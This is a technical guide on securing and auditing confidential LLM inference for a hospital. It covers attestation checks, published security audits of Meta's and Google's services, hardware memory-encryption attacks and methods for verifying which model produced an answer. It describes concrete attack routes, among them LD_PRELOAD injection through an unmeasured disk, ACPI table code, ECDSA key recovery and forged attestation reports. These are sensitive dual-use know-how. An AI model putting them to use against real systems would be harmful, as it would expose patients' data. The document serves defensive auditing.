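After each step, the server copies the chosen tokens from the GPU to the CPU, normally while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode the copy goes through the encrypted buffer, and unmodified SGLang waits for it to finish. In Asad and Grunseid's test, this cut GPU utilisation from 74 to 57 percent. Each command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In their vLLM test, which used about 185 commands per step, this delay added more than two milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5.

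Software changes can remove most of this slowdown. The server can leave the copying to a separate thread, so the main program doesn't have to wait. It can also record a whole step in advance and submit it to the GPU as one command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141 to 4 percent.

With patched software, Asad and Grunseid measured losses below 1 percent on one GPU at moderate prompt lengths, and 6.5 percent in the worst case. However, they used a 72-billion-parameter model, while the losses of up to 39 percent were on an 8-billion-parameter model. A fixed delay matters less for a larger model because each step takes longer, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the patch.

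Yin and Wang recovered part of the loss by turning off vLLM's overlapped scheduling, which normally improves speed. Throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 for the best unprotected result. They ran each main test only once, so small differences in their results are unreliable. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate causes, so nobody can tell how much of their H100 loss came from software.

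#### An estimate for the hospital

The 1.5 and 3 percent results came from tests with answers of about 2,000 tokens. GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process a prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. With 1,024-token prompts, 512-token answers and 32 requests in progress on eight GPUs, the loss was 10.1 percent. This is close to the hospital's 500-token answers and 29 requests per engine, although the hospital's prompts are longer. Its engines also use only two GPUs each, which should reduce the encrypted traffic.

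A 10 percent loss would cut the machine's peak from 35 requests a second to about 31.5, so the hospital would need 11 percent more capacity at busy times. Before signing, it should test its own model with the patches it will use.

Restarts also take longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a protected B300 with the standard loader, and about 8 seconds with their rewritten version.

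### Checks before the first record leaves the hospital

The hospital's software should make these checks whenever it opens a connection, and send no patient data until all of them succeed.

| Check | Accept only if | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The CPU report and all eight GPU reports cover the random number just sent | Reuse of an old report |
| Origin | Every signature leads to a root certificate already stored at the hospital, and no certificate on the way has been revoked | Reports from software that imitates a chip |
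| Firmware | CPU and GPU versions meet a minimum that the auditor updates after each security notice | Genuine chips with known flaws |
| Mode | Debugging is off and all eight GPUs are in confidential mode | Protection that exists but isn't switched on |
| Software | The measurements match a release in the public log that carries the auditor's signature | Secret, unreviewed or withdrawn builds |
| Weights | The measured settings contain the expected hash of the weights, and the approved loader enforces it | A different model file |
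| Connection | The report names the key that protects this connection | A relay that reads the notes |

If a check fails, the software should record which one and try another approved server. It shouldn't offer staff a button to continue anyway, because an attacker could cause a failure and wait for somebody to press it.

The hospital can keep connections open for an hour and check each one 24 times a day, instead of repeating the checks for each of its million daily requests. If the firm restarts the CVM with other software, the connection's keys disappear from memory, and the hospital's software has to run the checks again before it sends the next record.

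## Finding the gaps in an attested deployment

A server can pass all the hospital's checks and still leak patient notes. The measurement may leave out a file that changes how the software behaves, or the checking program may accept evidence that an attacker can fake. Reviewers found both problems in Meta's Private Processing before it launched. The service summarises WhatsApp messages inside confidential virtual machines (CVMs).

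Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on the service in February 2025. They had the source code and access to running machines, and they assumed the attacker could be a Meta engineer with physical access to the servers. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) explains how an attacker could use them and what Meta did about each. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) draws lessons for other developers.

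### Settings and hardware tables outside the measurement

When a WhatsApp CVM started, it read a disk image supplied by the host machine. The disk contained certificates, settings and proofs from the release log, and the measurement covered none of it. One file set environment variables, named values that Linux passes to a program at start-up. The variable LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load a chosen library before the program's own code.

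An engineer with access to the host could have put a malicious library on the disk, disguised as a log proof called evil.json, and named it in the LD_PRELOAD environment variable. The library would have run with full administrator rights and could have replaced the main service with one that copied messages, and the measurement would still have matched. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of environment variables, with values of at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

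The second gap was in the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. In a virtual machine, the host supplies these tables, and they can include small programs that the kernel runs while it sets up a device. Hess and colleagues invented a device whose program would write a test value to a chosen memory address. When they started the CVM, they found the value there. An attacker could have read messages or keys in the same way. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the CVM's own kernel runs the program and can access the decrypted memory.

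Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash. That hash is part of the measurement, so an attacker can't change it unnoticed.

The hospital could have the same problem with vLLM, which has a start-up option for logging prompts. If the hosting firm set that option in an unmeasured file, the hospital would see the right image, the right weights and a valid report even though vLLM was logging patient notes.

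### Evidence that an attacker could fake or reuse

AMD fixes flaws in its security processor through firmware updates, so WhatsApp's app required a minimum firmware version, which it read from the hardware report. But the firmware writes that report, so compromised old firmware could put a newer version number in it.

AMD's certificates provide a version number that the firmware can't change. Each chip derives a different signing key for each firmware version, and firmware can derive keys only for its own version and older ones. Suppose an attacker controls version 3 and the app requires version 9. The attacker can write 9 in the report but has to sign it with a key that AMD has certified for version 3. The app now compares the two numbers and rejects the report. The comparison doesn't help if the attacker has broken the chip's bootloader, because that also exposes the keys for future versions.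 Researchers had already broken the bootloader on AMD's Zen 3 chips by briefly disturbing the supply voltage.

The reports also lacked a random number from the client, so a server could present the same report to every user. Hess and colleagues describe an attack in which engineers buy an AMD chip, start the genuine WhatsApp image on it, and extract the private key through a physical attack. They then place an ordinary computer between the users and the real service, where it presents the old report, reads each message and passes it on. Extracting the key once in a private laboratory would have given them lasting access. Meta's servers now include a random number from each connection in the report, and the app checks it.

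A fresh report doesn't prove who owns the chip that signed it. Signing keys from compromised AMD chips are freely available online, according to Hess and colleagues, and AMD still issued seven-year certificates for those chips. Anyone with such a key could sign a fresh report containing any measurement. Meta's partial fix is to record each server's chip when it first enrols the machine and publish a hash of the chip's certificate in a log at Cloudflare. Outsiders can check the log for known stolen keys, but they can't confirm that the listed chips are in Meta's buildings or that nobody has tampered with them.

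The GPUs had a simpler gap. The CVMs switched on the GPUs' confidential mode but never checked the GPUs' own reports. A fake device could have posed as a protected GPU, recorded the data, and sent the work to a real GPU running without protection. Each CVM now checks the reports before starting the main service.

### An image that outsiders could not rebuild

When the review began, Meta compiled its CVM bootloader by hand and stored it in an internal folder. Hess and colleagues show how one engineer could have used this process to hide a backdoor. The bootloader should compare all 32 bytes of each start-up file's hash with the expected value. The engineer could have replaced it with a version that compares only the first four, and included the change in a routine release. Meta would then have approved the new measurement and published it in the log.

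Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough that the engineer can use ordinary computers to vary a malicious start-up file until its hash begins with the right four bytes. Matching all 32 bytes is infeasible. The altered bootloader behaves normally in every ordinary test, so a reviewer would have to notice a tiny change in machine code to catch it.

Meta introduced automatic builds from recorded source code, with checks on where each component came from. This makes a change to the images much harder to hide from Meta's own staff. It helps outsiders much less, because the images still weren't fully reproducible when Trail of Bits checked the fixes.

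### What Meta fixed before launch

Trail of Bits spent five more engineer-days in April and May 2025 checking the fixes.

| Result | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The two partly fixed high-severity issues are the missing link to Meta's own machines and the images that outsiders can't rebuild. Trail of Bits opens its 2026 article by saying that all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model were patched, which is more favourable than the detailed results. It later gives the totals as 16 issues fixed, four partly fixed and eight unfixed.

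The way Meta hashes folders has an unfixed issue that matters to anyone who logs a hash of a model or its instructions. Meta hashes each file in a folder, sorts the hashes by file name, and hashes the resulting list, but leaves out the names. Suppose a folder contains one set of instructions for long conversations and another for short ones. An engineer can rename the files so that the service uses the short-conversation instructions for long ones, and the folder's hash stays the same. Meta replied that these files can't run code and that its access controls limit the risk, but these limits only reduce the damage and don't prevent an engineer from renaming the files.

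Another unfixed issue is in the tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens. It looks up each piece of text in a table, and a malicious host may be able to infer the text by seeing which parts of the processor's cache the tokeniser uses. Hess and colleagues didn't attempt this attack and recommended further study.

The review excluded physical tampering, AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, and the services run by Cloudflare and by Fastly, whose relay hides users' internet addresses. It also didn't examine the open-source model software comprehensively. Meta then replaced its PyTorch-based inference software with vLLM to fix a different issue, so the program that handled messages at launch was not the one the consultants had examined in February.

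### What NCC Group added, and where its reviews stopped

Meta hired a second firm, NCC Group, for a review in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings from 115 person-days of work, roughly twice the effort of Trail of Bits' main review. Meta fixed 16 findings, accepted the risk of four, and left one low-risk finding open because of planned development.

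Both firms found the unchecked firmware version and the log proofs that never expired. NCC Group listed the missing expiry among its three most notable findings, while Trail of Bits rated it informational, so an auditor shouldn't rely on severity labels alone to decide what to read. NCC Group also found that the host could attach extra network cards to a CVM and use them to carry data out. This is not among Trail of Bits' 28 findings, which is a good reason to hire two firms.

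NCC Group excluded from its audit the services of Cloudflare, Fastly, AMD and NVIDIA, and the many software packages the service depends on. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare and Fastly have contractual duties to Meta and not to WhatsApp's users, so the protection against collusion depends partly on their fear for their reputations. Bakos Lang and colleagues also consider hardware attacks infeasible as long as the logs include device IDs. This seems too optimistic, because a device ID doesn't reveal whether somebody has opened the machine.

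NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute for Google, 15 of which went into the public summary. The scope excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps, the two ends of the connection that a user most needs to trust. The consultants also had to take Google's word for some claims, such as that only three programs handle raw user data. Google showed them over a shared screen that those programs didn't save the contents of memory to a file when they crashed.

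The architecture also determines which attackers the service can protect against. In Google's design, a phone encrypts its data for a Google key. Borg Prime, which manages programs across Google's network, checks the server's hardware report and issues a token. A separate key service decrypts data only for servers with that token. NCC Group concludes that this protects users well against a malicious employee but not against Google as an organisation. If the hosting firm copied this design, the hospital would have little protection against a dishonest operator.

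The Google review also describes a check that can pass without checking anything. A function in the open-source connection library verifies that each successful attestation result belongs to the current connection. If there are no successful results, the function reports success. NCC Group says this shouldn't happen in normal use, but recommends that the function fail in that case. Trail of Bits found a related fault at WhatsApp, where the main service started even if the check on its model files had failed. An auditor who tests only valid inputs would miss both faults.

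### Reading secrets from encrypted memory

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 showed that somebody with access to the hardware can defeat the memory encryption that all these checks rely on. The attacks exploit deterministic encryption, which means that when a processor writes the same data to the same address with the same key, the same encrypted value appears on the wires to the memory chips. Server chips don't vary the encrypted value with each write because that would require extra stored values and more memory traffic.

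Suppose one memory location records whether a patient is in the psychiatric ward. Someone monitoring the wires to memory sees only two encrypted values there. If they submit a request for an invented psychiatric patient and see which value appears, they can tell whether each later patient is in the ward without decrypting anything.

The same method can reveal a signing key. Many hardware reports carry ECDSA signatures, a standard type. For each signature, the signer picks a secret one-time number *k* and calculates

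s = k<sup>−1</sup>(h + r·d) mod n

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is the hash of the report, *n* is a public constant, and *r* and *s* form the signature. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to get the private key:

d = r<sup>−1</sup>(s·k − h) mod n

The signing program handles *k* in small pieces and writes intermediate results to memory. An attacker who matches the encrypted results against known values can work out *k*, and can then compute the signing key from a single signature.

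WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used this approach on Intel's older SGX technology with DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, by a group led from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory instead. Its circuit board, costing about $50, sits between the processor and the memory module and redirects one address to another, so the attacker can capture encrypted data and put it back later. Bakos Lang and colleagues had pointed to the underlying weakness shortly before. AMD records which program owns each part of memory in a table without cryptographic protection, so an attacker who builds custom memory hardware could change it.

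TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended the attack to the DDR5 memory in current servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers recovered attestation keys from fully patched machines and used them to forge reports that passed verification. Requiring the latest firmware doesn't prevent this. They also got GPU workloads to pass attestation while running without protection. An attacker can forge a CPU report for software that never ran in a CVM, so the hospital can no longer rely on the CPU report to show that the GPU reports came from the right machine.

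Hess and colleagues advised Meta to use only AMD chips from Zen 4 onward, because nobody had published voltage attacks on them. Those chips use DDR5 memory, so the advice was weaker two months after publication.

#### Whether physical access is out of scope

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to prevent such physical attacks, which is consistent with their published threat models. Whether this reassures the hospital depends on how likely an attacker is to get physical access to the servers.

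An outside attacker who can't easily enter the cloud company's data centre could instead buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home, and forge reports that name the approved software. The attacker would still have to redirect the hospital's traffic. The vendors' reply is reasonable here if the hospital also accepts only chips on a known list.

An insider's access depends on their job. An administrator at the hosting firm works remotely and can't touch the machine, but can redirect traffic to another one, so the chip list matters even more. A technician at the cloud company can open the server. Locks, cameras and numbered seals make that harder to do unnoticed, and the vendors' reply in effect leaves this protection to the cloud company.

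The reply fails if a dishonest operator owns the hardware, because the operator can attack a chip on the list and no later report will show it. The hospital is better off because its hosting firm rents the machine from the cloud company, which can supply the chip list and control the building. The firm could cheat this way only if the two companies colluded.

If a key does leak, it is hard to revoke. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, AMD's revocation lists cover its intermediate certificates but not those for individual chips. The hospital would need its own list of rejected chips, since a stolen key's certificate can stay valid for up to seven years.

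#### Attacks and fixes in 2026

Some attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, published StackWarp, an attack that lets a malicious host disrupt programs inside an AMD CVM. It relies on simultaneous multithreading, which runs two tasks on one processor core. AMD supplied a microcode fix. Meta had already turned off multithreading on its hosts after Trail of Bits recommended doing so for other reasons.

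In February 2026, Google and Intel published a joint review of Intel's TDX. One flaw could have let a host make a protected virtual machine debuggable while moving it between servers, and so expose its memory. Intel fixed that too. The hospital can deal with both attacks by raising its minimum firmware version. For deterministic encryption, it has to rely on the chip list and the locks until it can move to hardware with a different design.

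### Machines that nobody attests

Even an unforgeable report covers only one CVM. Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers what this would mean for an international treaty that limits AI training. Suppose a company declares that it uses its 10,000 GPUs only to answer users' requests, but secretly trains a model on 1 percent of them. Each GPU does 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, and the treaty's strict threshold is 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in total.

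10,000 × 0.01 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z gives a rough estimate of 100 days, assuming the GPUs run at full rated speed throughout. At 40 percent of that speed, a more cautious assumption for training, the company would need about 289 days, or 58 days if it hid 5 percent of the GPUs instead of 1 percent. In each case, a small undeclared share is enough to cross the threshold within a year.

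An auditor can't close this gap by collecting more reports from the declared machines. Measuring the building's total electricity use might not help either, since those GPUs would also have drawn power for the declared work. Gloria Z suggests looking for the different patterns that training a model and answering requests produce in power use and network traffic, and combining this with surprise challenges and repeated calculations. She thinks there is no settled way to put a tight limit on undeclared computing.

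The hospital has a smaller problem because it cares only about its own requests, not everything the hosting firm does. It encrypts the notes to a key held inside the attested CVM, so a second virtual machine can't read them unless the attested software passes them on. If the eight GPU reports identify eight different GPUs, that machine has none left to run a hidden copy of the model.

The remaining danger is that a request bypasses the checks. If one ward still uses old software that skips them, the gateway could send that ward's notes to any server. The hospital can detect this by comparing its own list of requests with the requests sent over connections that passed every check.

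### Tests for an attested service, in order

The auditor should start with the tests whose failure would make later results worthless. The hosting firm should provide a separate copy of the service and invented patient notes for tests 3 to 7.

1. Find out whose software checks the hardware report. It shouldn't be the hosting firm's alone.
2. List everything the CVM accepts from outside, including disks, start-up options, environment variables, hardware tables, network cards and model files. Mark each item as measured, checked by measured software, or neither. Any "neither" is a finding.
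3. Change each item on the list, one at a time. Either the measurement should change or the CVM should refuse the item. Renaming two instruction files should also change their hash.
4. Make each check fail. Send an old report, a wrong random number, an expired log proof, a proof from a test log, and no report at all. The hospital's software should send no notes in any of these cases.
5. Present a report whose firmware version differs from the one in the chip's certificate, and another from a genuine chip with outdated firmware. The software should reject both.
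6. Rent a CVM from a different cloud company and start the approved image on it. Its report will be genuine and its measurements may well match. If the hospital's software accepts it, an attacker with any extracted key could impersonate the service.
7. Remove one GPU's report, then replace it with a report from another machine. The CVM should refuse to start the inference server.
8. Rebuild the image from source, or check the build records for the parts that nobody can rebuild. Ask who could change each of those parts alone.
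9. Visit the data centre. Compare the chip IDs with the hospital's list, check the seals, and ask who can open a server without a second person present.
10. Compare the hospital's requests with the attested connections for a full day, and ask the hosting firm to explain every request that doesn't match.

Tests 3 to 5 are easy to automate, so the firm can repeat them for every release. The auditor should repeat test 2 whenever the firm replaces a major component, as Meta did with its inference software.

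## Checking that the answers came from the stated model

If the hosting firm's service passes all ten tests, the hospital has good evidence about the software on the machine but none about any particular summary.

A firm's software records can be correct even when its answers are wrong. The firm could send some requests to a smaller model on a machine that the records don't cover. It could also compress the right model, for example by having vLLM convert 16-bit weights to 8-bit numbers as it loads them. The file on disk would still match the developer's hash, so the hospital would notice only if the measurement covers that setting. A GPU routine can have a bug that appears only at certain batch sizes, and a load balancer can send requests to a server that runs approved software but has the wrong configuration for them. Swapping or compressing the model saves the firm money, but bugs and misrouting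 also happen to honest firms.

### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. At the hospital, that would be 8,000 summaries a day. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

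Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends many messages. If every message had an independent 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong server, a user would have a 30 percent chance of at least one misrouted message after about 45 messages. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse service than others.

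The second fault, which began on 25 August, was a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes made the routine for picking the most probable tokens drop the most probable one. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests these two faults affected.

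Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August and deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with an ordinary load-balancing change. A complete deployment log would have listed that change correctly without marking it as a mistake.

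Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its customers had no good way to check this, because deliberately switching some requests to a cheaper model could also have caused intermittent bad answers.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Two copies of the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a mismatch between a service and an auditor's trusted copy doesn't prove that the service used a different model. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the server normally draws each token at random using probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the server always takes the most probable token, but answers can still differ.

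The cause is rounding, which a fuzzer also has to rule out before it reports a mix-up between requests. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a sum depends on the order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0

0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 0.1

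In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the very large sum.

The order in which a GPU routine adds numbers can depend on the batch size. If the batch contains one request, a routine may split a long sum between two processor units and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains many requests, each unit can handle a whole sum and calculate a + b + c + d. The hospital's batches average 29 requests per engine but change constantly, so the rounding in one patient's summary depends on how many other requests the engine is processing.

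When rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, the rest of the answer builds on the new token. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

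#### Making the arithmetic repeatable

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant GPU routines, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with one improved routine took 42. vLLM and SGLang now have modes based on this approach.

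The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing repeatable arithmetic forces its whole batch through the slower routines, which cut throughput by 56 percent in the paper's test. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74 percent. A 74 percent loss would reduce the hospital's peak capacity from 35 requests a second to about 9, which is less than its average traffic.

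*CoRun* keeps the standard routines and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches padded to a constant size with dummy entries. In one measurement, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard routines, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with this method.

The existing modes also don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities stayed identical, bit for bit, under different batches, cache states and ways of splitting the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in all 784 comparisons using vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With Gemma 3 4B, every repeatable configuration they tried on vLLM and SGLang had mismatches in every type of test.

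Qin and colleagues then built their own inference server, with a computer-checked proof that none of these variations affects the scores. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The server runs on only one GPU, so it couldn't serve the hospital's model, which needs two. The proof also doesn't show that the scores are right. As Qin and colleagues point out, a server that always returned zeros would be repeatable too.

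Changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change the answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. An auditor who wants an exact match therefore needs the same number and version of GPUs as the hosting firm, running the same software. Otherwise the check has to allow for small differences.

### Three ways to check an answer

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | Cost | If the operator behaves well only for tests it recognises |
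|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests through the API | Ordinary access and a trusted copy of the model | Complete swaps, strong compression | Many requests, no change to the server | Fails |
| Recomputation against stored commitments | The weights, or a proof from whoever holds them, and a record of each answer | Swaps, compression and many routing or software faults, even in a small share of requests | About 1 KB of storage per token, a rerun of each sampled request | Works if the auditor chooses after the operator has committed |
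| Zero-knowledge proofs | A commitment to the model, and a version that uses whole-number arithmetic | Any departure from the committed calculation | Minutes of computing per proof | Works if the operator proves every answer, or commits before the auditor chooses |

#### Statistical tests

The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service's API (the interface that customers' programs use) and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied such a test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the published weights. Compression, a bug or a changed setting could explain such a result, so it doesn't prove dishonesty.

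Rare substitutions are much harder to find. Suppose the genuine model begins its answer to some prompt with "The" half the time, and the substitute never does. If the firm swaps the model for every request, five answers in a row without "The" are suspicious. If it swaps 1 percent at random, the share of answers that start with "The" falls only from 50 to 49.5 percent. The auditor would have to repeat the prompt about 108,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of detecting that drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

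#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced an answer. Checking the proof takes the auditor far less work than rerunning the model. According to *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), operators don't use such proofs routinely because existing systems take a lot of computing and require the model to use only whole numbers, which is inefficient on modern GPUs.

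In 2024 the developers of zkLLM, a proof system, reported that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving each of the hospital's million daily answers would keep about 10,400 machines running around the clock. Proving a sample of 300 answers would take about 75 machine-hours, which is affordable, though proofs for the hospital's own model might take longer. Because that model's weights are public, the hospital has little reason to pay for a proof that hides them.

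#### Recomputation

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a sampled request and compare the scores. The auditor can give the model the prompt and the finished answer together and get the scores for all 500 positions in one pass, instead of generating the answer again one token at a time. TopLoc, a checking method from 2025, uses this shortcut, according to Guo and colleagues.

The shortcut also changes the order of addition. Qin and colleagues compared scores from the two ways of processing an answer, using vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The scores matched in all 384 cases with the Llama model, but in only 5 or 192 of 384 with the Gemma model, depending on the GPU routine. The auditor therefore needs a tolerance for score differences that is wide enough to accept an honest server but narrow enough to detect a compressed model.

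### IMMACULATE

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE to set such a tolerance and to work with secret weights. It has four steps:

1. Before the service starts, the operator publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. While answering, the server records the model's scores at each point where it makes a choice. Usually the choice is the next token. In some models it is also which specialised part, or "expert", to use. The server sends a commitment to this record along with the answer and the token count.
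3. The auditor sends randomly chosen requests that look like an ordinary user's, and asks for a proof only after the answer and the commitment have arrived.
4. The operator reruns the request on the full-precision model, forces it to make the same choices, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the new ones.

Without the forced choices, one different token could make the two runs diverge, and their scores would no longer be comparable. The proof also confirms that the recorded scores lead to the recorded choices, and that those choices produce the delivered answer and token count.

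A model may score more than 100,000 possible tokens at each step. To save space, the server can record only which tokens scored highest, without their probabilities. Guo and colleagues estimate that this record takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models. Their detection results use the probabilities, however, so an auditor should check whether the smaller record works equally well.

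The total variation distance measures the gap at each position. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, if the record gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and the rerun gives 0.55 and 0.45, the distance is 0.05. A request counts as suspicious if the distance exceeds a threshold at too many positions. The table shows the results for a service that claims to run Llama 3 70B with 16-bit numbers.

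| What actually ran | Positions with a distance above 0.1 | Requests flagged, depending on the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed model | 0.017% | None in the tests |
| The same model with 8-bit numbers | 1.7% | 5.3 to 9.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42 to 99% |

Compression is much harder to detect than substitution. The check flagged between 1.3 and 10.3 percent of compressed requests across the four models tested. Guo and colleagues chose a strict threshold to protect honest operators. They estimate that it wrongly flags fewer than one request in 100,000, but this is an extrapolation from tests of only thousands of requests.

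Even a low detection rate is useful if the auditor checks enough requests. Suppose an operator compresses the model for 10 percent of requests and the check flags 1 percent of those. If the auditor checks 3,000 requests a day, the chance of at least one flag that day is about 95 percent. But Guo and colleagues would reject an operator only after more than three flags in a day, which lowers the chance of catching the cheating on any one day to about 35 percent. Reaching 95 percent would then take about a week.

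Recording and committing reduce the server's throughput by 0.3 to 1 percent. Producing the proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer on a GPU. Guo and colleagues describe the design as needing no trusted hardware, but their prototype produces its proofs inside an Intel TDX enclave, so it still depends on Intel's protection, though the GPU servers do not. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave but would require much more computation.

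### The hospital's 300 recomputations

The hospital can use the same records without the slow proof because its auditor can download the weights. At 1 KB per token, the records for 500 million output tokens a day take up 500 GB, so the hosting firm would need 3.5 TB to keep them for a week. That is modest for a firm that runs GPU servers, but 500 times the size of the hospital's metadata log.

After each day's commitments have arrived, the hospital picks 300 of that day's requests at random. The firm hands over the records for those requests, and the auditor checks them against the commitments and reruns the model. If the firm substituted another model on 1 percent of requests, and every recomputed substitution shows, the formula for test requests gives the chance of catching at least one:

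1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

The 300 answers contain 150,000 tokens, which the hospital's machine produces in about 26 seconds at its average rate. Checking therefore uses few resources compared with storing the records.

The figure of 300 recomputations assumes that every substitution is detectable, which is optimistic for subtle changes. At a 42 percent detection rate, the lowest that Guo and colleagues measured for a smaller model, the auditor would need about 710. At the 1.3 percent rate for a compressed model, the auditor would need about 23,000. With that many checks, even one false alarm per 100,000 requests gives about a one-in-five chance of wrongly flagging an honest firm, so a single flag shouldn't count as proof of substitution.

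Recomputation requires the full prompt, including the patient's notes. The hospital could run the recomputation on its own GPUs or in a confidential virtual machine it has checked, so that the auditor sees only the distances.

Recomputation could also catch faults like Anthropic's. If a routine drops the most probable token, the answer won't fit the recomputed scores, at least where that token was much more probable than the alternatives. Recomputation can reveal cross-request contamination if the contaminated scores differ enough from those of a clean run. It would not reveal mistakes that the stated model makes even when it is served correctly.

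### Operators that behave well only when audited

Like the test requests for the log, statistical tests work only if the operator doesn't recognise them. IMMACULATE's guarantee also assumes the operator can't tell an auditor from a user.

The hospital can drop that assumption by waiting until it has received the answers to choose which of its real requests to check. By then the firm has already committed to what it computed. If it had used a different model and then reran a chosen request on the genuine one, the new scores wouldn't match the commitment. For this to work, the hospital's software has to reject answers that arrive without a commitment, and the firm mustn't be able to predict the random choice. The auditor also has to count a lost record as a failed check, because otherwise the firm could discard the records that would expose it.

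The firm might instead commit to invented scores. Guo and colleagues argue that this gains nothing, because an operator that could compute scores closer to the genuine model's with little computing could have served a better model. This argument may have a weakness, because scoring a finished answer takes less computing than writing it. The firm could let a small model write the summary and have the genuine model score it. The scores would then be correct, but some tokens would differ from those that the scores and the server's random numbers should produce. The auditor can catch this if the hospital sets the temperature to zero or supplies the random seed, the starting value for the random numbers. If the firm corrected every wrong token before sending the answer, the hospital would be getting the genuine model's output.

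If an insider altered only ten summaries a day, recomputing 300 randomly chosen summaries would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including one of them. The hospital should therefore also let doctors request recomputation of any summary they find suspicious.

### Checking token counts and bills

The hospital pays by the token, so the firm could also overcharge without changing any answer. The hospital can check most of the bill itself by running the model's public tokeniser on the answers it receives. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so the contract should specify which split counts. Guo and colleagues mention a proposal to charge by the character instead, which removes this way of inflating the bill.

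Hidden reasoning, the long intermediate text that some models produce and the customer pays for but never sees, is harder to check. A system called CoIn has the provider commit to a numerical summary of each hidden token in a Merkle tree, so that an auditor can check the count and test whether the text is relevant. Guo and colleagues point out that a provider could still write relevant filler with a cheaper model. IMMACULATE's proof also covers the token count, but Guo and colleagues support this part with a mathematical argument and didn't test it experimentally.

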